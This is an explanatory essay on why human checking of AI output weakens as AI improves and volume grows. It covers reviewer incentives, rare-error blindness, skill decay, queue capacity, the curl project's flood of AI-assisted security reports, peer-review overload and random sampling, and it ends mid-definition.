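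People adjust their effort to how good the AI seems. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters judged résumés with an AI's help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse one, which was 75% accurate, stayed more alert and got better with practice.

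Checking less can be reasonable. The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leaves the uncertain ones to people. This policy makes sense as long as the AI's confidence reflects its accuracy.

### Free riding on other people's checks

In the example so far, whoever checks an answer also bears the loss if it is wrong, but voters on a question-and-answer site mostly don't. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 later readers $2 each, or $200 in total. At a 10% error rate, a check that keeps wrong answers from spreading is still worth $10 to the readers together, but only 10 cents of that goes to the voter. Even if every answer were wrong, the voter would gain only $1 from a $5 check. The real gain is smaller because one downvote rarely decides what happens to an answer. The site therefore depends on voters who read answers anyway, because they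 need them or enjoy the subject.

A team of reviewers has a similar problem. At a 10% error rate, an answer that one colleague has checked and passed has about a 5.3% chance of being wrong, so a second check is worth about $5.30. After two clean checks, a third is worth about $2.70, less than it costs. The third reviewer can reasonably skip the check, but only if the other two actually did theirs. If all three assume that somebody else has checked, the answer goes unchecked. Making one named person responsible for each answer is an easy way to prevent this.

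Skipping a check harms nobody else when the person who skips it bears the consequences, as when a programmer tries a suggested command on a scratch copy of a project. It does harm when an approval passes the risk on to people who assume someone has checked, such as a customer who receives a drafted letter. A voter who doesn't want to spend the $5 can simply abstain.

### Paying reviewers to stay alert

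An employer can try to make up for the missing incentive with pay. In 2025 the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed that this gets more expensive as the AI improves, and called the result the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) give a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker receives an AI's answer and chooses how hard to check it. More effort raises the chance of catching an error. The employer can see whether the final answer is correct but not how much effort the worker made, so pay depends on correctness.

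If a worker gets a bonus for each correct answer, checking raises the chance of earning it by *e* × *d*. The bonus must therefore be at least *c* / (*e* × *d*) to make checking worthwhile. With the figures above, that is $100 at a 10% error rate and $1,000 at 1%. Nearly all of the money pays for answers that were right before anyone checked them.

Yin and colleagues prove that with bonuses of this kind, the pay needed grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*. More elaborate rules that depend only on accuracy, such as a prize for a good month or a comparison with other workers, may slow this growth but can't stop it. Random spot checks don't help either, because almost every sampled answer is right.

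The result rests on the assumptions that workers know the error rate and care only about money and effort, and that the employer can't fine them. With fines, the average wage bill wouldn't have to grow, but at a 1% error rate the fine for a single missed error would be $1,000, and few people would take such a job. Real reviewers also have professional pride, although Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, warns that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when the AI rarely fails.

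Yin and colleagues propose paying workers to correct planted errors. Suppose one answer in 20 contains a planted error, a worker who checks corrects half of them, and each correction earns $200. Checking then earns the worker an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 = $5 per answer, which is enough to make up for the effort however rarely the AI itself makes a mistake.

| AI's error rate | What a check saves | Bonus needed per correct answer | Average bonus per answer with planted errors |
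| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $10 | $100 | $5 |
| 5% | $5 | $200 | $5 |
| 1% | $1 | $1,000 | $5 |
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $10,000 | $5 |

Workers must not be able to recognise the planted answers. If workers can only approve or reject answers, the operator also has to penalise them for rejecting correct ones. Otherwise, they could earn every bonus by rejecting everything. Yin and colleagues assumed how workers would respond to the bonus without testing it on people.

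The scheme also doesn't increase the value of a check. At a 1% error rate, the employer in the table pays $5 for a check that saves $1. The check would be worth paying for if a missed error cost $2,000, because it would then save $10.

Bastani and Cachon also point out that people can oversee an AI more cheaply if they can tell where it is likely to fail. Suppose the AI gets 1% of answers wrong, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the answers. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a check there is worth $10 again. A workplace that depends on review may therefore do better with an AI that has a slightly higher error rate but fails predictably.

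### Rare errors are easier to miss

People who are trying hard to find something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for target objects in pictures that imitated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

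Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

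Reviewers who check less as AI answers improve are partly responding sensibly to the odds. Suppose a certain kind of odd-looking sentence appears four times as often in wrong answers as in correct ones. An answer containing one is wrong 80% of the time if half of all answers are wrong, but only about 4% of the time if 1% are. A reviewer who rejects only what is probably wrong will reject the answer in the first case and pass it in the second. People may also get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

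The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including pairs of searchers and forced slow responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* suggests that the bursts work because people keep expecting targets afterwards. So an operator wants reviewers to expect errors if the planted errors are meant to keep them alert, but not if they are meant to measure the normal catch rate. Planting errors may not be the best use of time, though. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen every image.

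Direct tests on AI-written text are hard to find. Most experiments on the effect ask people to spot something in a picture or a scene, such as a gun, which a trained eye can recognise by its shape. Errors in text may lack any such visible sign, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. But the reasoning about odds applies to text too, and in studies of AI output, reviewers caught the smallest share of errors where errors were rarest. An operator could settle the question for one queue by copying the method of Evans and colleagues. The operator would add 50 wrong answers to the ordinary stream over several months, then have the same reviewers judge them again, mixed with 50 correct ones.

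If the effect does hold for text, checking is worth less to the reviewer. At a 1% error rate, a check that catches half of the errors saves $1, while one that catches a quarter saves 50 cents.

### Skills that fade without practice

The worry that automation weakens the people who supervise it is older than AI chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where machinery had taken over the routine work, leaving operators to watch it and step in when it failed. Stepping in took more skill than the routine work, but the operators no longer got the daily practice that had kept up their skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents. It calls the evidence for agents "emerging", and much of what it cites concerns earlier kinds of automation.

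*The Institutional Window* (2026) contains a simple model of the problem. People gain skill when they work through a case that the AI got wrong, and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work through a share of cases equal to

γ / (φ*e* + γ)

where φ is how fast they learn from the AI's failures and γ is how fast they forget. With invented values of 1 for φ and 0.1 for γ, the share is 50% at a 10% error rate and 91% at 1%. The better the AI, the more of its work people have to do themselves to stay in practice.

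That conclusion depends heavily on how much people learn from cases the AI got right. If such a case teaches a tenth as much as a failure, the share needed at a 1% error rate falls from 91% to 48%. If it teaches just as much, the share falls to 9%. People learn trades partly from good examples, so the true ratio is probably well above zero, but the model doesn't measure it.

### Making checks cheaper or mistakes costlier

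If reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking gets easier or when they have more to lose from a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 people worked on mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They followed its wrong suggestions less often when an explanation made checking the suggestion much easier than solving the maze, and when a correct answer earned them more money. Explanations may have so often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier studies because reading and checking them took about as much work as doing the task.

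A cue can also help by showing people which answers to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing how uncertain a language model was. Without any cue, or with cues on individual words or word fragments, how much participants checked didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. With a cue for the whole answer, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, which still left about half of the wrong answers unsearched.

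Higher stakes also help people find rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find them faster and more accurately, but a target's frequency influenced people more than its reward did.

Outside the laboratory, invented citations allow a rough comparison between people who are penalized for missing errors and people who aren't. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing them, and Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs because the penalty for getting caught is worse than the effort of checking. Scientific reviewers face no such penalty. Cao cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in which at least 50 had a fabricated citation that all of the paper's three to five reviewers had missed. The two professions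 also differ in many other ways, and Cao gives no figures for how many lawyers check.

### The burden of checking at work

Checking takes a lot of effort partly because it has no obvious end. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) cites Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, on this "verification burden". The writer of a report generally knows when it is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

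The formula gives a rough rule for when to stop checking, since each check that finds no error lowers the chance that one remains. In the example with a 10% error rate, one person should stop after two checks, for the same reason that a third reviewer should skip the check. But using the rule requires an estimate of the error rate, which an employee reviewing an AI-drafted report rarely has.

When employees skip the check, a colleague may have to spend that time later. Wilkins describes Stanford survey findings on "workslop", AI-generated reports and memos that look passable but make more work for whoever receives them.

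Wilkins concludes that AI's errors are erasing its productivity gains, but gives no figures for time spent checking. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites firmer evidence from a field experiment by the research group METR. Experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools. The experiment used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's. The 19% also covers all of the programmers' work, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from checking.

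### The objection that better AI needs less checking

Checking less is sometimes the right response to an AI that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an operator handles 1,000 answers and the error rate falls from 6% to 4%, which is below the break-even point for checking, so the reviewers stop. Before, they caught half of the 60 errors and 30 got through. Now all 40 errors get through, but the total cost falls from $11,000 ($6,000 in losses and $5,000 in checks) to $8,000. Stopping was the right decision if the operator bears the losses. If customers bear them, the operator saves $5,000 while customers lose another $2,000.

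The objection is weaker when better AI also leads people to use more of it. Three times as many answers at half the error rate contain 1.5 times as many errors:

- 1,000 answers at 10% contain 100 errors. If reviewers catch half, 50 get through.
- 3,000 answers at 5% contain 150 errors. If reviewers catch half, 75 get through.
- At 5%, a check is worth exactly what it costs. If reviewers therefore stop checking, all 150 get through, three times as many as at the start.

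Each reader is still better off, because any one answer is more likely to be right. How much the total number of failures matters depends on the damage they do. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of serious failures is what counts in fields such as patent examination, court filings and peer review. In those fields, errors can do severe harm, no machine can test whether a submission is correct, a person or organisation is held responsible for mistakes, and anyone can submit as much as they like. By contrast, in a hospital with a fixed medical staff, the number of AI-assisted diagnoses depends on the caseload, so making answers easier to produce doesn't automatically mean more of them.

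So the objection holds when errors fall faster than volume grows. If volume triples, the error rate has to fall below a third of its old level. The objection also holds when a machine can catch the errors, or when the people who stop checking bear the losses and judge the AI correctly. In Qi and Wang's model, workers who overestimate the AI withdraw too much effort, and over some range a more capable AI then makes the combined results worse. When workers judge the AI correctly, the combined results improve as the AI does.

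### What a legal duty of oversight can secure

Some laws require human oversight even when reviewers think it isn't worth the effort. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, makers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most question-and-answer sites and code reviews fall outside these rules.

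Under the original Act, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An operator should confirm the date in the current text of the Act.

The duties can ensure that there is a named overseer, training and a working stop button, because an inspector can check that these exist. They may also make checking easier if designers respond by putting the evidence next to the answer. But they can't ensure that overseers are attentive. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a minimum time per decision, and Mitchell and colleagues note that such frameworks include little about whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

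Fines under the Act normally fall on companies, so they change a reviewer's incentives only if the company changes the job. A lawyer who files an invented citation, however, signs the document personally, and anyone can look the citation up. An employee who approves a subtly wrong credit decision leaves much less evidence that they didn't read it. To show that its overseers do read, a company could publish the share of planted errors they catch, though neither article requires it.

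## Comparing the volume of answers with the time available to check them

Even reviewers who want to check every answer can run out of hours. Suppose 20 volunteers each give a site five hours a week, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Together they have 6,000 minutes, enough for 600 answers a week:

weekly capacity = reviewers × hours each × 60 / minutes per answer

The volunteers can check 600 answers a week at ten minutes each, so they keep up if 500 arrive. If 1,000 arrive, either the backlog grows by 400 a week or they spend only six minutes on each answer.

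Whether to check 600 answers for ten minutes each or all 1,000 for six depends on how many errors a reviewer can still catch in six minutes. Suppose 10% of the answers are wrong and a ten-minute check catches half of the errors. Checking 600 answers then catches 30 errors. Checking all 1,000 for six minutes each also catches 30 if the catch rate falls to 30%. Shorter checks therefore catch more errors only if they keep more than three fifths of the original catch rate. Operators can measure the catch rate by timing reviewers on answers with planted errors, but I suspect few do. Dashboards show backlogs but not missed errors, so a manager under pressure will probably shorten the checks whether or not that catches more errors.

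### Why queues lengthen before capacity runs out

Volunteers who can check 600 answers a week will struggle to keep up well before arrivals reach that rate, because answers come in bursts. Idle time on Tuesday cannot be used to check answers that arrive on Friday. Only spare capacity can clear the backlog from a burst, and that capacity shrinks as arrivals approach the limit.

| Arrivals a week | Share of capacity used | Time to clear 100 extra answers | Average time until a decision |
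| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 83% | 1 week | 1.7 hours |
| 550 | 92% | 2 weeks | 3.4 hours |
| 590 | 98% | 10 weeks | 17 hours |
| 599 | 99.8% | 100 weeks | 1 week |

The last column comes from the simplest model in queueing theory, in which the average time in weeks is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). The model assumes random arrivals and treats the volunteers as one checker who works around the clock, so real delays would be longer. The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern, which is that the wait doubles each time the spare capacity halves. If two of the 20 volunteers go on holiday, capacity drops to 540 a week, and unchecked answers start to pile up on a site with 550 arrivals a week.

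Overloaded reviewers can also save time by approving whatever looks normal, or by judging the author instead of the answer. Stack Overflow's moderators did something similar when they banned answers based on their source. An author's record is useful if it predicts the quality of their next answer, but a record earned by writing their own answers may be a poor predictor of the quality of those they now get from an AI. Judging by reputation also shuts out newcomers with something good to contribute.

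### What happened to curl's bug bounty

The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars and servers. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and a team of seven decides whether it is real. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published running figures on these reports.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | – | over 15% |
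| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | "a small fraction" |
| April 2026 | about twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | more than 1 a day | – |
| Several days in October 2026 | about 10 a day | – |
| One week in November 2026 | 8 in the week | none |

Checking reports strained the curl team even at a low volume. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were obvious AI "slop". He wrote that each report took three or four team members between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all the time a volunteer had that week.

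curl had paid for confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, a little over $100,000 for 87 of them, or roughly $1,150 each. A reporter with a 5% chance of being right could therefore expect about $57 per report, and AI had made reports very cheap to write. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Stenberg suspected that the money explained much of the problem, but the announcement on daniel.haxx.se also gives some evidence against this. According to HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, other open-source projects that paid bounties had seen no meaningful increase over the same year.

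Reports dropped sharply in February, when curl also moved its reporting to another platform. When it returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying for reports, it received more than before, but they were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) reports that the slop had stopped and the confirmed rate had recovered. Ending the bounty clearly didn't reduce the volume for long, and it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the better quality because AI models had improved in the meantime.

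Better reports meant more work. The team received twice as many reports and the confirmed rate tripled, so it had about six times as many real vulnerabilities to handle. For each one, somebody has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days and that higher-quality reports take longer. At ten reports a day, even the lowest estimate from 2025, 1.5 hours per report, comes to 105 hours a week, while Stenberg, who works on curl full time, normally puts in about 50.

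By May, Stenberg was warning that the backlog would grow unless the curl team handled reports about as fast as they arrived. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) describes the project's plan to accept no security reports from 1 July to 3 August. In October, after the worst week so far, the project decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but he hopes more people will share the work.

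A single automated scan can now deliver weeks' worth of reports at once. In early November curl received 45 findings from a scanning programme run by Anthropic, about six weeks' worth at one a day. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to daniel.haxx.se. One finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Another 25 arrived in the first week of December, days before a release, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 5 December 2026 that the team had postponed them all until after the release.

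The confirmation rates aren't strictly comparable over time, because the team has raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg has said he intends to reject more reports about flaws that would never affect a real user. That may well be sensible, but overload can lead reviewers to reject reports, as well as approve them, because it's easier than checking.

### Code contributions

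curl also receives more pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026 describes a steep rise over about a month in requests made with AI. Some contributors sent long AI-written explanations, and he suspected that they didn't understand their own changes. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

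By late November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 21 November that he now spends more time reviewing their work than he used to, but he gave no hours. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they had seen a similar increase in security reports, though people with the problem were probably more likely to answer.

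### Journals and conferences

Scientific publishing has had a shortage of reviewers for much longer. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) collects the main figures from publishers' own reports. Elsevier's parent company, RELX, reported that submissions to its journals rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. Springer Nature reported a rise of over 30%, to 3.1 million. At 20% growth a year, submissions double in less than four years, compared with 12 to 18 years at the 4–6% typical of scientific publishing in much of the twentieth century.

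Over roughly the same period, reviewers became harder to recruit. Silverchair, which supplies publishing software, found that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. An editor who needs two reviews must now send about nine invitations instead of five. But scientists may still be accepting about as many reviews in total, because the number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years in Silverchair's data. The decline began long before ChatGPT. In six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

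AI probably explains part of the recent growth in submissions. Achim cites an estimate by Kusumegi and colleagues that researchers produce between 24% and 89% more manuscripts after they start using language models, depending on their field and background. Some of the extra papers add very little. Cao describes formulaic papers that each test one statistical association in a public US health database. Their publication rate rose about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available, and hundreds of them analysed the same pairs of variables.

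It is harder to establish how many errors reviewers miss as a result. Cao cites a count of invented citations in ICLR papers, made by Esau and colleagues at GPTZero. The company sells AI-detection tools and benefits from a high number, although anybody can look up a citation and see whether it exists. The count includes only invented citations that reviewers missed, so we can't use it to work out what share they caught or whether they did any better when they had fewer papers to read.

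Another machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, received 23,918 submissions and accepted 6,352, about twice as many as the year before. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, then organised an event in which people used AI agents to test the papers' claims rather than just their citations. They attempted to reproduce 2,226 papers and found at least one false or disputed claim in 23% of them. These figures come from Scott's newsletter *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review*, which appears to be largely AI-written, so they need checking against Hugging Face's own report.

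Even if the figures are right, 23% is not the share of bad papers, because separate teams reached opposite verdicts on the same claims in 242 papers. If those papers are among the 23% (about 512 papers), the checkers disagreed about nearly half of them. One case does show a reviewer running short of time or effort. The conference accepted a paper and singled it out for special attention even though one of its reviewers had admitted to not checking all the proofs carefully, and the agents found an error in its proof.

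### Cheap production and expensive checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the spread of AI in terms of the cost of automating work and the cost of checking it. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), the cost of automation is falling fast, while the cost of checking is hardly changing, because people have limited time and need years to gain the necessary experience. As a result, AI agents do more work than people can audit.

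Suppose a firm spends $50 writing a report by hand and $20 checking it, and AI cuts the writing cost to $1. The total falls from $70 to $21. Skipping the check used to save 29% of the total and now saves 95%. The firm keeps that saving, while much of the risk passes to whoever relies on the report. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "hollow economy", in which output grows much faster than its usefulness. They want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their unchecked work causes, which would remove much of the reason to skip the check.

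The number of people who can check answers could also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over many of the junior tasks they used to learn from. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray cites research finding that employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. That doesn't yet show a shortage of future experts, and Catalini also expects AI to help people learn faster.

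The weakest assumption is that checking time stays roughly fixed. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) points out that checking time depends on how new the material is and who checks it. An expert may take minutes to assess a claim that takes a beginner days, and a short answer can contain an assumption that takes longer to examine than a long summary of familiar work. AI can also help with the checking, but better models may produce so much more material that the total work of checking still grows. The paper's example is OpenAI's release of more than 700 mathematics manuscripts.

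They also argue that unchecked work becomes a liability only once somebody relies on it. If an AI drafts 1,000 answers a week but people use only 300, the volunteers need 50 hours to check those 300, half the time they have. An operator should therefore count the answers that people will act on, provided the rest stay unused.

### How cheaper production can reduce verified knowledge

In Achim's model of peer review, cheaper research can reduce the amount of knowledge that review establishes. This can happen even though nobody submits more papers, the number of researchers stays the same, and the editor makes the best decisions possible with the information available.

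The main assumptions are:

- Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning roughly how large and ambitious it is.
- Researchers want thorough reviews, because these establish the value of their work.
- A larger project takes more effort to produce and more time to review. Stronger researchers are more willing to take on extra scope, even if they get a less thorough review in return.
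- Reviewers are volunteers, and they give more time when they expect an hour of reviewing to establish more knowledge.
- AI makes projects cheaper to produce but doesn't make reviewers' time any cheaper.

The editor would like to give most of the reviewers' attention to the best work. Since quality is hidden, the editor has to use scope as a sign of it, which works only while weak researchers find large projects too expensive to imitate. A weak researcher will stay with a small project if

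gain from the review given to large projects ≤ extra cost of producing one

Suppose that gain is worth 6 to a weak researcher and the extra effort of imitation counts as 8 on the same scale. Imitation isn't worthwhile then, but it becomes so if AI halves the extra effort to 4.

The editor can respond by demanding even larger projects, but reviewers then have more to read. The editor can also make imitation less attractive by giving large projects less scrutiny than they deserve and small ones more. The last option is to stop distinguishing between the two groups. Each response takes reviewers' time away from where it would establish the most knowledge. Achim proves that as production costs fall towards zero, keeping the original difference in treatment would eventually require more reviewing time than any fixed budget allows.

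Reviewers then notice that each hour achieves less, so they give fewer hours. In one version of the model, the burden of each additional hour rises in proportion to the hours reviewers already give. Suppose also that 10% more reviewing time would produce 5% more verified knowledge. If poorer screening alone reduces verified knowledge by 3%, reviewers respond by giving about 2% less time, and the total loss grows to about 4%.

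Beyond some level of technology, neither verified knowledge nor reviewing time can rise, and both may fall. They level off if the editor ends up treating everyone alike, and under some further conditions they keep falling. The proof shows that such a level exists but not where it is, so we can't use the model to tell whether any real journal has reached it. Less verified knowledge needn't leave society worse off overall, because research takes fewer resources to produce.

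The result reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. The editor then has no imitation to deter and can give each project the review it merits. Easier production makes more projects worth undertaking, and both verified knowledge and reviewing time rise or stay the same.

Some evidence supports the premise that outward signs of quality are losing their value. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more sophisticated writing was associated with better publication prospects in papers people wrote themselves, but with worse prospects in papers written with AI. This finding concerns style rather than scope, though, and the long decline in accepted invitations could have many other causes.

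curl's experience suggests that the model and the capacity calculation describe separate problems. In 2025 the team received only a few reports a week but couldn't easily tell the real ones from the invented ones, which is close to the problem in Achim's model. By 2026 many reports included a working demonstration of the flaw, so part of their quality had become observable. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, calls the reports typically accurate, though AI still often mistakes a plain bug for a vulnerability. Screening had become easier, and the team was more overloaded than ever because there were so many reports worth reading.

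### Limits and fees at the point of submission

Rules that depend on honesty or on stable identities are easy to evade. Before ending its bug bounty, the curl project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day.

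A quota per person works only when a few people send most of the submissions. If 100 people post eight answers a week each and another 200 post one each, a weekly limit of two per person cuts the total from 1,000 to 400, which the 20 volunteers can handle easily. If 1,000 people post one answer each, the same limit has no effect. curl's limit of two open pull requests should stop one person from flooding the queue, but it can't do much about a record number of contributors.

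A submission fee discourages people whose reports are unlikely to earn a bounty. Under curl's old bounty, a reporter with a 1% chance of being right could expect about $11 per report, so a $20 fee would have made careless reports unprofitable. Someone with a 50% chance could expect about $575, so the fee would have made little difference to them. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. The second objection is stronger now that curl pays nothing, since even a careful reporter would lose money.

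In Achim's model, a flat fee can keep people from submitting at all, but it doesn't stop weak researchers from imitating strong ones, because both kinds of project cost the same to submit. A fee that rises with a project's scope does stop them. In the example above, an additional fee of 3 for large projects brings the extra cost back to 7, which is more than the weak researcher's gain of 6. A strong researcher who gains 12 from the more thorough review would still pay it. In Achim's simplest case, with two types of researcher, such a fee fully restores the result that would occur if quality were observable, once production costs are low enough. Achim notes, however, that journals typically charge a flat fee, and cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged for submission, with a median fee of $143. The same fee is also a much heavier burden for a researcher without a grant.

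A journal could instead pay reviewers for their time and charge authors for it. Achim shows that cheaper research would then increase the total benefit after costs, but only if the contract ensures that reviewers work carefully, which paying by the hour or by the report doesn't do.

Better screening seems more promising where most submissions are bad. Suppose the volunteers spend one minute on each of the 1,000 answers, reject half, and give the remaining 500 a full ten-minute check. That takes all 6,000 minutes they have, although they would need some slack to avoid long queues. But if only 10% of the answers are wrong, rejecting half would discard at least 400 correct ones. At curl in 2025, about 95% of reports contained no vulnerability, so quick rejections could have saved a lot of work. In 2026, roughly 15% described a vulnerability and another 43% an ordinary bug, so even a perfect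 screen could have rejected only about 42% without losing useful reports.

When most submissions deserve attention, the remaining options are to check fewer of them, check each one faster or find more reviewers. The site in the example needs 40 volunteers instead of 20 to handle 1,000 answers a week with the same slack as before. AI may also help with recruitment. Five of curl's newcomers in 2026 had at least ten changes merged by late November, and volunteers were taking on many of the bugs that other people's AI tools had found. For now, though, Stenberg also has to review the newcomers' work.

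## Choosing what to check when not everything can be read

Suppose the site with 20 volunteers now gets 2,000 answers a week, of which 100 (5%) are wrong. The volunteers can check at most 600, or about 500 if they keep some slack for busy days, so at least 1,400 go unread. Financial auditors face the same problem. The standard cited by the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, lets them test everything, pick specific items or take a sample. Picking items well catches more errors than random sampling, but only a random sample shows how good the whole batch is.

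### What a random sample shows about a batch

If the volunteers check 100 of the 2,000 answers at random and find five wrong, the best estimate is that 5% of the batch is wrong, with a 95% range of about 2% to 11%. With 400 checks and 20 errors, the range narrows to about 3% to 8%. The precision depends mostly on the sample size, so 100 checks would be almost as informative about a batch of 200,000.

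An operator who checks *n* random answers and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong, the chance that *n* random ones are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use the 3/*n* rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial.

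If 100 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3%, so about 57 of the 1,900 unread answers could still be wrong. The sample estimates the overall error rate but can't show whether a particular unread answer is correct. A 3% risk may be acceptable for a question about formatting a date but not for one about a drug dose, and the person who asked about the dose can't tell whether their answer is wrong.

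The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error they look at. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If reviewers catch only a fraction *d* of the errors they look at, the limit becomes 3 / (*n* × *d*), or 6% if the volunteers catch half. An operator can measure *d* by planting errors. Such corrections can be large. GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) raised its estimate of the tax lost each year to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion to allow for what its examiners had missed.

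This kind of sampling comes from factories. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed acceptance sampling in the late 1920s. An inspector takes a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. The US military used the method for bullets in the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the military could not test every bullet because none would have been left to ship, but that skipping the tests risked failures in battle.

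Suppose an operator checks 50 answers from each batch and releases the batch if at most two are wrong. With perfect checking, the operator would release 92% of batches with a 2% error rate, 54% of those with a 5% rate and 11% of those with a 10% rate. NIST stresses that the purpose is to decide what to do with the batch, not to estimate its quality. Even at a 2% error rate, a batch of 2,000 answers contains 40 wrong ones. The rule works only if the operator can hold the answers back until the check is done, which a public site usually can't do.

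Small random samples are good at exposing common failures but often miss rare ones. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI companies' research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If staff would fail to explain a quarter of the pieces, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail to explain only 1%, the chance would be about 16%.

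### What a partial check shows about a long answer

Reviewers sample within answers too, as when somebody checks five claims in a long report and approves the whole. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate what such an approval is worth. They call it the predictive value of a pass, meaning the probability that the whole text is reliable, given that a partial check found no error. Their formula uses these symbols:

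- *n* is the number of claims in the text.
- *f* is the number of false or unsupported claims in an unreliable text. A reliable text has none.
- *b* is the number of claims the reviewer checks, picked at random.
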